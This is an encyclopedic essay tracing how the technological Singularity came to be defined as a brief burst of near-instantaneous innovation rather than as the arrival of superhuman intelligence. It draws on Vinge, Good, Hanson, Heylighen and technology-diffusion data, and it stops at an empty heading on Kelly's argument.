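# The technological Singularity defined as a short period of seemingly instantaneous innovation

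## Where the idea of instantaneous innovation comes from

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical turning point after which technology will have changed the world so much that people living before it could not have predicted the result. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge named the idea in the early 1980s and published its best-known statement in 1993. The word's meaning has changed since then, and people often use it to mean different things.

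The tempo definition of the Singularity is based only on the speed of innovation. It describes a brief period in which innovations as large as the personal computer or object-oriented programming (a way of building software out of units that each combine some data with the operations on it) arrive so fast that they seem instantaneous. This definition is often attributed to Vinge, but he defined the Singularity by the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and expected great speed to follow from that. The tempo definition gradually replaced this superhuman definition in obituaries, novels, web pages and conference blurbs, and most of the steps are documented.

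### Von Neumann and Good

The oldest text is Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory and the theory of computing and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. He wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

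This single sentence describes acceleration as something people can already see, and the singularity as whatever that acceleration seems to be heading for. It doesn't mention thinking machines or a length of time. It also gives no date for the conversation and leaves unclear which of the two friends came up with the phrase "essential singularity". In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Both men knew the term, but nothing shows that Ulam intended the technical sense.

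The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in 1965, in a passage that *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes at length. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

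Good's premises imply that a better machine will be designed, but not that this will happen quickly, as the word "explosion" suggests. The design could take an afternoon or twenty years. His remark about the last invention also fits a little awkwardly with the picture of people receiving a rush of innovations, because new things would keep coming, perhaps faster than ever, but people would no longer be inventing them.

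### What Vinge wrote

Vinge told the interviewer Blaschke in 2003 that he had first used "singularity" in his own sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the key lines, which begin, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." When that happens, Vinge wrote, history will have reached an intellectual transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. In those lines he says roughly when the change will come ("soon"), but not how quickly it would happen once it started. As a novelist, he complained that nobody could now write a realistic story set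 more than a century ahead without putting a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

The idea of innovations arriving closer and closer together comes from Vinge's fiction. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people who spent the crucial years in "bobbles", devices that cut them off from the flow of time, return to an empty Earth and try to work out what happened. Brand retells what they find in *The Singularity*, a chapter of his 1999 book *The Clock of the Long Now*. Technology had been speeding up its own development, and innovations that used to take years were coming in months and then in days, until the record stopped.

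This is probably the most vivid precursor of the tempo definition. Its characters, however, use the word Singularity for "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", with those models beyond human intelligence, rather than for the acceleration itself. The shrinking intervals are a clue that the survivors find in the ruins. Vinge meant the idea as more than a plot device. *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001) quotes an afterword in which Vinge told readers that, barring a general war, they would live through the Singularity themselves.

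Vinge delivered his 1993 essay at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. The essay opens by calling the acceleration of technological progress the central feature of the century, but it attributes the coming change to the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. Vinge saw four ways this might happen. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. Links between people and machines might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. He wrote that he would be surprised if such entities were created before 2005 or after 2030.

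Vinge argued that greater intelligence would make progress faster, and that faster progress could produce a still more intelligent entity "on a still-shorter time scale". He reasoned from evolution. Animals adapt to problems and even invent things, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each variation in the real world. People can run the tests in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Something that ran those mental tests at much higher speed would differ from people roughly as people differ from other animals.

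Vinge added a claim about timing, which Good's argument lacked. The evolutionary comparison gives decent support to the idea that smarter minds find solutions sooner. It gives much less support to the idea that each new mind takes less time to build than the one before, since the next mind might also be harder to design. The whole speed-up depends on this second idea, but Vinge made only the modest claim that there "seems no reason why" progress would not go this way.

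In the passages that people remember, Vinge wrote that the change would, from the human point of view, throw away all previous rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within the next century. The Singularity "will probably occur faster than any technical revolution seen so far", because it involves an intellectual runaway. He asked what the world might look like a month or two afterwards, or even a day or two. He hedged nearly all of these claims with "perhaps" or "probably".

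Vinge also listed the faster spread of ideas as a symptom that the Singularity was approaching. When he began writing, a new idea took decades to spread through the culture. By 1993 he put the lead time at about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older. The magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), includes the symptom but omits the estimate.

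Vinge gave his own definition in a parenthesis just after the quotation from Ulam. He thought von Neumann appeared to be "still thinking of normal progress", not of superhuman minds. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," Vinge wrote. Without it, he said, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The tempo definition describes something close to this glut, with large innovations arriving faster than anyone can take them up, but Vinge meant it as the outcome without a Singularity.

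The essay is less consistent than that one parenthesis suggests. A few pages later, Vinge describes a future in which computer hardware stalls and nothing ever wakes up, and there he calls the essence of the Singularity "the intellectual runaway". A runaway implies speed, so this line gives some support to a definition that includes it. But the runaway is one of intellect, so a burst of new gadgets from ordinary engineers would not qualify.

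Vinge's reading of von Neumann was also a guess based on one sentence. He returned to it in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, where he granted that his idea and von Neumann's had much in common because both ended in an unknowable future. They differed in the cause, which for Vinge was fundamentally that technology "creates something that is smarter than human".

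### Speed as a side effect

The question of whether speed belonged in the definition came up explicitly in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea. Thirteen of them did. Vinge answered them, and everyone then argued for two weeks on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*).

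The philosopher Nick Bostrom was one of the thirteen. In his contribution to *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, he separated three claims that people conflated: Verticality (extremely fast technological development), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom asked whether they were all part of what the word meant. If the first two came true and the third failed, people could say either that there was no Singularity or that there was one and Vinge had described it wrongly. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not talk past each other.

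Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the list, reduced the case to two claims. Superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for some more years, and it would bring forms of progress that are qualitatively harder to understand than past ones. Neither claim is about speed. He called Verticality "just a plausible side effect of the creation of superintelligence" and believed in it mostly by analogy with the past.

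Hanson quoted that answer in his own message, also headed *Singularity*, and was not satisfied. He argued that most people would accept that changes this large are possible over a billion years, and that the radical part of Vinge's view was the claim that they would probably take a few years. Hanson wanted an analysis to support that claim, but Vinge had offered an analogy. Hanson seems right that the controversy is about speed, since few people would dispute a transition that took a thousand centuries. Speed can therefore matter a great deal to whether anyone should care about the Singularity without being what the word means.

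Even Bostrom relied at least partly on speed to decide whether a change counted as a singularity. In the same comments, he considered a case in which engineers learn to build things atom by atom but nobody has built a superintelligence. Progress would be very fast by present standards, but he did not think there would be a singularity, because the design problems would be huge and it would presumably take several years before most goods were made this way.

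Vinge himself told Blaschke in 2003 that the basic idea had not changed significantly, and he again defined the Singularity by beings smarter than humans in every way that we think of humans as smart and creative. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that the word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a place where some regular property is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". He also left the length of the transition open, from a "hard takeoff" of perhaps under 100 hours to a "soft takeoff" of years. He counted even a soft takeoff as the Singularity, although it would be so gradual that people might argue over when it began and ended.

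### How speed moved into the definition

Other people were already defining the Singularity by speed before the 1993 essay. The earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is from April 1989, in Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction". A character explains, without mentioning superhuman minds, that Vinge envisioned the Singularity as a time when technology will change so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us".

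*Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen, 1996), a web essay, came closest to the current tempo definition. Daniel Clemmensen argued that progress feeds back on itself because more people contribute to it than before, each has more time for it, and some of what they make is better tools for further progress. Occasionally this feedback crosses a threshold that permanently raises the rate of progress. His examples were the printing press and the computer. At the last threshold, people become able to produce the equivalent of further thresholds "in very rapid succession". He admitted that this was not a true mathematical singularity, but thought the rate would be so high over so short a time that "there is no effective difference".

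Vinge identifies the Singularity with the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which then leads to rapid change, whereas Clemmensen identifies it with the rapid succession of innovations itself. Clemmensen considers a slightly superhuman entity on the internet the most likely trigger, with molecular machines, genetic engineering and brain implants as other candidates.

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen went further and attributed to Vinge an argument for infinite knowledge. In *The Socio-technological Singularity*, a page of the Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen (1997) introduced Vinge as having proposed that "technological innovation is racing towards a singularity". He wrote that scientific discovery doubles about every fifteen years, and that this period is shrinking because people communicate and process knowledge more efficiently. Vinge "would argue", he continued, that the period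 must at some point reach zero, which would mean an infinite amount of knowledge in a finite time. Vinge's 1993 essay does not contain this argument, and in his 2005 talk he denied that infinity was needed. Further down the same page, Heylighen gave Vinge's actual reasoning, about teams of people and computers becoming superhumanly intelligent, and warned readers to take these models as metaphors. He also cited a chart in which the delay between a discovery and its practical use shrinks to nothing by the year 2000, which is a second sense of "instantaneous".

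Brand made a smaller shift in emphasis. He wrote that the metaphor of the Singularity answers the question "What happens if our technology just keeps accelerating?" He reported that many people had adopted Vinge's term as shorthand for coming acceleration and convergence, and he reproduced a 1994 slide from the defence contractor Hughes Aircraft in which more powerful technologies replace older ones at ever shorter intervals. But he kept this separate from Vinge's own view, which he stated accurately. For Vinge, the tipping point comes when machine intelligence, or machine-enhanced intelligence, passes the normal human level and takes over its own progress. Brand also suggested that the metaphor appealed to people because it matched the distortion they already felt from the pace of events. That may explain much of the drift, since people have experienced change that felt too fast but have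 never met a superhuman mind.

The futurist John Smart introduced the word "instantaneous". Smart (2001), in *What is the Singularity?*, predicted that in some 20 to 140 years the rate of self-driven technological change would undergo a singularity, "becoming effectively instantaneous from the perspective of current biological humanity". The end of that phrase recalls Vinge's "from the human point of view", but Smart dropped Vinge's "perhaps". Three years later the Acceleration Studies Foundation reused much of the sentence on a page for its annual conference, Accelerating Change's *What is the "Technological Singularity"?* (2004). Technological change would now overtake human beings and look to them "effectively instantaneous", both in how fast it improved itself and in how much each improvement mattered. The same page opens by applying the term "Singularity" to scenarios for greater-than-human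 computational intelligence, so a reader could come away with either definition, or with both without realizing that they differ. In the 2004 wording, "instantaneous" describes the technology's improvement of itself, which is different from a new product reaching people's desks.

None of these writers used the tempo definition's two examples, the personal computer and object-oriented programming. Clemmensen used the printing press and the computer. Vinge's 1993 essay uses neither of the definition's examples, and his 2005 talk compared the Singularity with the printing press, agriculture and fire before settling on the rise of humankind as perhaps the closest analogy. The definition's examples are best taken as unattributed illustrations of how big an innovation has to be.

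Speed is still part of how more recent philosophical writing defines the singularity. In *rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author describe the singularity hypothesis as positing "a period of rapid technological progress" that begins once AI systems can contribute to AI research.

### The tempo definition among its rivals

The term "Singularity" had many meanings by the time researchers began to survey it. Sandberg counted nine in *An overview of models of technological singularity*.

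| Meaning | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Something smarter than humans comes into existence |
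| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict |
| Phase transition | The world shifts to a new form of organisation |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity at a finite date |

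Sandberg classified Smart under accelerating change, Good under the intelligence explosion, and Vinge under the prediction horizon, but noted that Vinge's 1993 essay uses several meanings of the term at once. He thought that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible.

The tempo definition fits the inflexion point of a logistic curve better, in one respect, than it fits accelerating change, because no short period stands out on an exponential curve. Suppose knowledge *X* grows according to the logistic equation *X*′ = *r*(*K* − *X*)*X*, where *K* is everything there is to know and *r* sets the pace. Growth is slow at first, because there is little to build on, and slow at the end, because little remains to find. It is fastest at *X* = *K*/2, and the climb from 10 to 90 percent of *K* takes about 4.4/(*rK*) units of time. If *rK* is large, that climb is a brief burst with a beginning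 and an end, as the definition requires, and it is centred on the moment when progress starts to slow down.

Sandberg also treated the speed of a singularity as a question separate from the nine meanings. A singularity might run on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. His simplest model shows that a singularity defined as superhuman intelligence can happen without any acceleration. In it, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows along a straight line, *a* + *bt*, and eventually passes the human level. The change might still look sudden, because people are poor at telling apart degrees of less-than-human intelligence and would notice little until the machines came near their own level.

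Amnon Eden, who had co-edited a collection of essays on the Singularity, concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that every careful account of a Singularity by the middle of this century combines three characteristics: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration means growth in the rate of some quantity, though authors have chosen different quantities, such as computing power per dollar, economic output and the spacing of milestones in evolution. Discontinuity means a turning point beyond which people cannot foresee events. The tempo definition clearly includes acceleration. It includes discontinuity only if a burst of innovations also prevents people from foreseeing what comes next, and it does not include superintelligence.

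A footnote in the same report suggests that the third is easy to leave out. Eden notes that he and his co-authors did not mention superintelligence in the definition they gave in their 2013 collection, because they took it to be implied.

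## Four quantities that the definition runs together

The tempo definition doesn't specify what is speeding up, which a definition based on speed has to do. Its wording fits several quantities, and one of them could be extreme while the others stayed ordinary.

### Rate, gap, lag and growth

Let *N*(*t*) be the number of innovations above some chosen size, such as "at least as important as the personal computer", that people have put to use by time *t*. The rate of innovation, *r*(*t*), is the number that arrive per year, or *N*′(*t*) in calculus notation. The gap is the average time between innovations, so it equals 1/*r*(*t*). At four innovations a year, the gap is three months. If innovations arrive irregularly, the intervals vary around that average, so three big innovations in one month wouldn't by themselves show that the rate had changed.

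The lag, *L*, is the time between an invention and its wide use. People easily confuse it with the gap, the time between two innovations, because both are lengths of time. The remaining quantity is the growth rate of *r*, its percentage change per year, or *r*′(*t*)/*r*(*t*). If *r* grows by 7 percent a year, it doubles in about ten years, and the gap halves in the same time.

"Instantaneous innovation" can mean that the gap between large innovations has almost vanished, or that the lag between an invention and its widespread use has almost vanished. Taken literally, "near-instantaneous acceleration" instead describes a sudden jump in the rate of innovation, or in the rate's growth. For example, the rate could jump within a week from one large innovation per decade to one per year, but people would still wait about a year for the next one.

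Suppose a world gains an invention as important as the computer every day, and each takes 20 years to spread. The gap between inventions is one day, and the lag before wide use is 20 years. After the first 20 years, about 7,300 inventions are partway through spreading at any moment (365 a year for 20 years), and one more comes into wide use every day, because a constant lag delays every invention equally. In another world, everyone adopts each invention overnight, but inventors produce only one per century. The lag there is almost zero, and most people see one large innovation in their lives or none. Neither world is accelerating, since the rate in each is constant.

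### A lag that reaches zero

The chart that Heylighen cited in 1997 shows the lag between a discovery and its practical application. It came from Peter Peeters, who had written *Can We Avoid a Third World War Around 2010?* (1979). According to the Principia Cybernetica Web, Peeters took about a dozen fundamental discoveries and plotted each lag against the year of the application. The points followed a downward line that reached zero in 2000, which implied that people would apply later inventions virtually at once.

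The simplest objection is that Peeters's straight line doesn't stop at zero. A year after reaching zero, it gives a negative lag, which would mean that people applied a discovery before anyone had made it. Even if the line fits the older cases well, it has to fail somewhere near 2000, which is the only part of the line that matters for instantaneous innovation.

A dozen cases are also very few. A textbook chapter, *How Is Science Done?*, lists the years in which 18 ideas were conceived and realized. The lags range from one month for medical X-rays (December 1895 to January 1896) to 56 years for photography. If one plots these lags the way Peeters plotted his, the best-fitting straight line reaches zero in about 2021. Without photography, the line is nearly flat and reaches zero some time after 2900, so the date of the supposed turning point depends almost entirely on whether the list includes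 one nineteenth-century invention.

Larger collections of innovations give little support to the claim that the delay between an invention and its first practical use is shrinking. Arnulf Grübler's *Time for a Change* cites an analysis of several hundred major innovations over two centuries, in which this delay was typically 15 to 40 years. *Technological Rates of Change*, a set of slides by the Yale researcher Graedel, reports "no shortening" of the delay, citing work from 1996. Graedel's example of a long delay is the "secret communication system" that the actress Hedy Lamarr and the musician George Antheil patented in 1942. The US Navy thought it useless, and about 50 years passed before mobile phones used the technique.

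Heylighen acknowledged that the chart rested on just a few data points, and that instant application would not make scientific progress infinite. He added that the method gives different dates, or none, depending on the variable and the range of data. Peeters used it with some success to "predict" the First World War and the recessions of 1930 and 1974, but it didn't fit the Second World War. All of these events had already happened, so the successes are weak evidence.

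### How long technologies have taken to spread

Technologies now spread much faster after their invention than they once did. In *Technological acceleration*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen noted that the typewriter was patented in 1714 but was not common until the end of the nineteenth century, while CD players and video recorders took about ten years. Comin and Hobijn (2010) later measured part of this delay in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, which covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average.

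This lag ends when a country takes up a technology, which can be long before most people there use it. Records seldom show the year of adoption, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from the curve of the technology's use over time. In their model, a country that has just adopted a technology gains a lot from each new version, and gains less as versions accumulate. Use therefore climbs steeply at first and then bends towards a steady trend, so a curve that is still steep and bending suggests recent adoption. In the 2008 working version of their paper, they dated the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788. The method needs good data, and in 394 of 1,278 cases it put adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented. They discarded those cases.

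In the estimates Comin and Hobijn kept, countries took 4.3 years less to adopt a technology for each decade later it was invented. This rate was almost the same before and after 1950, so adoption times began to shrink long before digital technology. They added that the trend could not go on forever.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Some of its averages appear below.

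| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Whether such a trend ever reaches zero depends on the choice of curve. A straight line through the personal computer's 14-year lag, with Comin and Hobijn's slope, would reach zero for inventions of about 2006, close to Peeters's date. Fink and colleagues instead fitted the logarithm of the lag, so that it shrinks by a fixed percentage rather than a fixed number of years. They found that the lag fell by about 1.1 percent for each later year of invention, which halves it roughly every 62 years. Their formula gives about 77 years for an invention of 1820, 8 years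 for one of 2020 and three and a half for one of 2100, but it never gives zero. Since a negative lag is impossible, a curve of this kind is the more sensible choice near zero, regardless of which fits the older data better.

Lags have fallen much faster for technologies invented after 1990, by 5.7 percent for each later year of invention, but that figure is based on three generations of mobile network. Mobile networks spread quickly partly because they can use equipment and habits left by earlier ones. The data are also biased toward short lags among recent inventions because they end in 2023. A technology from 2009 can have a lag of at most about 14 years, and one that will take 50 years to spread can't be in the sample yet.

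Solar power and electric cars show that a fairly recent technology can still spread slowly, although electric cars are recent only if we date them, as Fink and colleagues do, from a 1973 General Motors prototype. People were driving electric cars around 1900. Reaction Wheel's *The Illusion of Acceleration* (2024) attributes such exceptions to technologies coming in waves. The early products of a wave spread slowly because the supporting equipment and skills don't exist yet, and later products spread faster because people already have them. The personal computer took 15 years to go from a quarter to three quarters of American households, compared with six for radio and five for television. People remember how adoption sped up during the latest wave and forget its slow start.

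An innovation can also spread quickly without being large. The electric knife reached a third of American households in about seven years, and the blender took three times as long, yet far more homes have blenders today. Graedel lists as a general pattern that the more important a technology is, the more slowly it spreads. If that holds, near-zero lags will be hardest to find among the large innovations that the tempo definition is about.

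Generative AI is probably the strongest case for a vanishing lag. According to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, generative AI had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while the telegraph and the car took about four decades to reach countries around the world. But this comparison measures the time from a product's release to its first users. The underlying techniques were already several years old, and having some users in every country is far from wide use.

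A falling lag can also make innovations arrive more often without any increase in invention. Suppose the lag shortens by *c* years for each later year of invention. Two inventions made a year apart then come into use 1 − *c* years apart, so new technologies arrive 1/(1 − *c*) times as often as inventors produce them. With Comin and Hobijn's trend, *c* is 0.43, and a typical country would receive new technologies about 1.75 times as often as the world invented them. If *c* were 1, inventions from many different years would all come into use at once. People would experience a burst of innovation made up of a backlog of earlier inventions, and the higher rate would end once the lag stopped falling.

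### A jump in the rate

In 1998, Hanson asked Vinge for an analysis to support Vinge's claim of speed. Hanson later made the best-known historical case for sudden jumps in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), which models estimates of world economic output over two million years as a sequence of "growth modes". Output doubles in a fixed time within each mode, and occasionally a much faster mode takes over.

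Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay *Economics Of The Singularity* gives rounded growth figures. The hunter-gatherer population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million in some 2 million years, doubling about every 250,000 years. With farming, the doubling time fell to about 900 years, so growth was roughly 250 times as fast. With industry, it fell to about 15 years, another 60-fold speedup, which raised annual growth from just under 0.08 percent to about 4.7 percent.

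Hanson calls these switches sudden because each took much less time than the previous economy had needed to double. The change to farming took a few millennia, around one percent of the previous economy's doubling time of 250,000 years, and it looks like a sharp corner on a chart of the whole period. The change to industry was less sudden by this measure, since it took a few centuries, perhaps a third of the farming economy's doubling time. Neither change would have looked instantaneous to anyone living through it.

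No infinity is involved, because both the old and the new growth rates are ordinary numbers. An economy that grows by 4.7 percent a year has a finite output at every date, however long it keeps growing. The same would be true after another jump of similar size. A 15-year doubling time that became 60 to 250 times shorter would be between three weeks and three months. (Hanson's essay gives "a week to a month", which fits better with the shorter industrial doubling time in one of his earlier models.)

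Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* objects that an endless series of jumps by a constant factor does lead to a mathematical singularity. It suggests that the factors decline instead, from 250 to 60 to 15, which would bring the next doubling time down to about a year. Hanson had already called an infinite series of ever-faster modes quite unreasonable to expect, and asked only whether there might be one more.

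Hanson's modes describe growth in output, so applying them to the tempo definition requires an extra assumption about how innovations affect output. If each large innovation raises output by the same percentage, the growth rate of output is proportional to *r*, and a 60-fold jump in that rate means 60 times as many innovations per year. If each innovation instead adds the same fixed amount to output, steady exponential growth requires *r* to grow exponentially, and Hanson's jump is a jump in the growth rate of *r*. Neither assumption is easy to test for the distant past. The early output figures come from population estimates, so the jump at farming is mostly a jump in how quickly the population grew.

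The size and sharpness of the jumps also depend on the model. When Hanson added exponentials, he needed a fourth one, with a 58-year doubling time, to bridge farming and industry. He preferred to combine neighbouring modes *x* and *y* as (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). With a large *a*, the total follows the bigger mode and the switch is abrupt, while an *a* near zero gives a very slow blend. The best-fitting *a* was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. In this version, the industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, about 144 times as fast as farming, and becomes the larger part of the economy only in 2020.

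A smooth hyperbola fitted much worse than the modes, with an average error of 10 percent against less than 2 percent, and it became infinite in 2004. Some of the modes' advantage is expected, because Hanson's models have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* still leaves open whether the much faster growth of the past two centuries came from continuous acceleration or from a new mode.

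The definition's example of a large innovation, the personal computer, also fits poorly with Hanson's account of jumps. He classed computers, along with fire and writing, as innovations that happen within a growth mode without changing its growth rate, and he found that no particular technology had visibly accelerated world output between 1950 and 2003. On this view, one more innovation the size of the personal computer would not produce a jump. A jump would require many more such innovations per year, or one of a much rarer kind.

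The definition's wording therefore allows four readings, which would leave different traces in the data.

| Reading | What it would look like in data | Does it require anything infinite? |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing gap | The dates of large innovations crowd together until several fall in the same week or day | Only if the gap is exactly zero. A gap of one hour means 8,760 innovations a year |
| Vanishing lag | Each invention is in wide use within days, however rarely inventions come | No. The lag could be zero with one invention per century |
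| Jump in the rate | The running total of innovations climbs along a straight line, then turns a corner onto a much steeper one | No. The rate is finite before and after, though a jump that took literally no time would make *r*′ infinite at that moment |
| Jump in the rate's growth | On a logarithmic scale, the number of innovations per year follows a straight line, then a much steeper one | No. The rate keeps rising but is finite at every date |

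## How brief the interval is, and to whom innovation seems instantaneous

A period is brief only in comparison with another length of time, and innovation may seem instantaneous to some observers but not others. Writers have proposed that the Singularity would last anywhere from a few hours to several decades, and they disagree about whether people living through it would notice anything strange.

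### From an afternoon to several decades

One of the shortest intervals is in Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" (1983), where the major changes happen in a matter of hours, as Vinge pointed out in his 1993 essay. Vinge (2005) used the story as his example of a hard takeoff, which takes perhaps under 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. He compared the start of a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought it might be impossible to plan for. His examples of a soft takeoff, which lasts years, were Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* and the forecasts of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

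Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff. In the mailing-list posts of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), however, he ranked a "very hard takeoff", spread across many small networked devices, as the most likely outcome and no Singularity at all as the second most likely, though he called it foolish to bet.

*Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), published after Vinge's death, contains a 2008 interview in which he gave two reasons for taking such speed seriously. The first was his old comparison with evolution, to which he added that Stone Age hunters must have looked impossibly quick to other animals. The second was the Slammer worm, malicious software that, as he remembered it, had reached the world's vulnerable computers in about 20 minutes. He thought a superhuman intelligence on such a network might therefore transform things "in an afternoon", though he admitted that most of his friends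 found this unbelievable. The worm is weak evidence for a burst of innovation, because it only copied a finished program. It shows that an invention can spread with very little lag, but shows little about how quickly anyone could produce the next one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, told the 1998 list that the Singularity would come between one hour and one year after the first machine with superhuman scientific ability. He based the estimate on what he called an amateur's grasp of fast hardware. Hanson doubted that the argument about computing power supported even the one-year figure. He reckoned that if computers came to dominate the economy and kept improving at their usual pace, the economy might double every two years, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough to count as Vinge's scenario.

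Kurzweil expected the transition to the Singularity to take decades. In The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that the transition was already in its early stages and that growth would look essentially vertical before the middle of the century. Decades can still count as brief on a long enough scale. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) compared the coming change to the Cambrian explosion, the "sudden" appearance of many complex life forms over millions of years, about half a billion years ago. He thought the new era might bring as much variety in decades.

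Whether a soft takeoff fits the tempo definition depends on how many large innovations it contains. Ten in 100 hours would arrive ten hours apart, while ten in five years would arrive six months apart. The slower pace would still be extraordinary by historical standards, but it would leave people time to buy each innovation and learn to use it.

A rising rate complicates the comparison a little. Suppose the rate of innovation grows exponentially from one large innovation a year to one a day. That is a 365-fold increase, or about 8.5 doublings, however long it takes. If the increase takes *T* years and the rate goes from *r*₁ to *r*₂ per year, the average number of innovations in that time is *T*(*r*₂ − *r*₁)/ln(*r*₂/*r*₁).

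| Length of the climb | Time for the rate to double | Large innovations during the climb |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 12 hours | 0.7 |
| 1 year | 6 weeks | 62 |
| 5 years | 7 months | 310 |
| 85 years | 10 years | 5,250 |

A five-year takeoff of this kind fits the definition well, at least near its end, since about 210 of the 310 innovations would come in the final year. The 100-hour version would probably end before producing even one. A hard takeoff needs a much higher final rate to produce a burst. It probably also needs machines to be the users, since an invention becomes an innovation only when someone puts it to use, and people can adopt very little in four days.

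Vinge's soft takeoff doesn't require anything like one large innovation a day. Superhuman intelligence might arrive over several years while the number of new products rose only modestly, and such a takeoff would not be a Singularity under the tempo definition.

### Observers who left at different dates

Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* helps show to whom innovation seems instantaneous, because its characters left ordinary time at different dates. In her review *Murder in deep time* (2009), Jo Walton noted that all of them come from the reader's future but some come from each other's past, which leaves them with different levels of technology and a good deal of resentment. A commenter on the review remembered two couples who left a few months apart, shortly before everyone disappeared, but warned that the details might be wrong. In the commenter's account, one couple had packed supplies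 from a local shop, as if for a weekend's camping, and was far better equipped than the other, which had spent its life savings on the best equipment available.

The blog essay *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012) describes a similar contrast in the novel. In the early twenty-third century, some slightly superhuman people learn to distil antimatter from the sun and build a time machine. Two years later, a slightly smarter group finds these projects boring.

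The innovations have the same dates for everybody in the story, but a traveller who left late has fewer steps to fill in than one who left decades earlier, and so can more easily follow the last years before the disappearance. Skipping time also makes any rate of innovation seem instantaneous. Someone who slept from 1900 to 2000 would wake to aeroplanes, television and the personal computer all at once, although they had arrived decades apart. The tempo definition therefore describes the world only if its observer is present the whole time.

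People living through a singularity might not experience a break. Michael Lorrey argued in the 1998 debate that a singularity is the horizon of a person's view of the future. As people become more intelligent, they can see further ahead, so the horizon moves away and nobody reaches it. He added that the internet culture of the time was already beyond some people's horizons.

Vinge conceded much of this in his answer of 19 September 1998. He agreed that someone who became greater than human would more properly see a horizon, and he wrote that "augmented participants might take it in stride". He still preferred "singularity", partly because he expected a change as large as the one from a chimpanzee to a human. He also thought that "horizon" wrongly implied that the same person would come out on the other side. To Vinge, the change from embryo to child was too large for a child to be aptly described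 as an enhanced embryo.

Moravec had made the same objection in 1982, when he and Vinge first met. Vinge told Orban that Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because he expected a participant to find the transition smooth. "I intend to ride that curve," Moravec said. Vinge came to accept that his claims about unintelligibility might be moot if people became smarter during the transition.

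This concession barely affects Vinge's own definition, because superhuman intelligence would still exist even if enhanced people passed calmly through its creation. It is a bigger problem for the tempo definition, because innovation that seems manageable to the people living through it doesn't seem instantaneous to them. Under that definition, the Singularity would have happened only from the point of view of people who weren't enhanced.

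### Kelly's argument that no date is special

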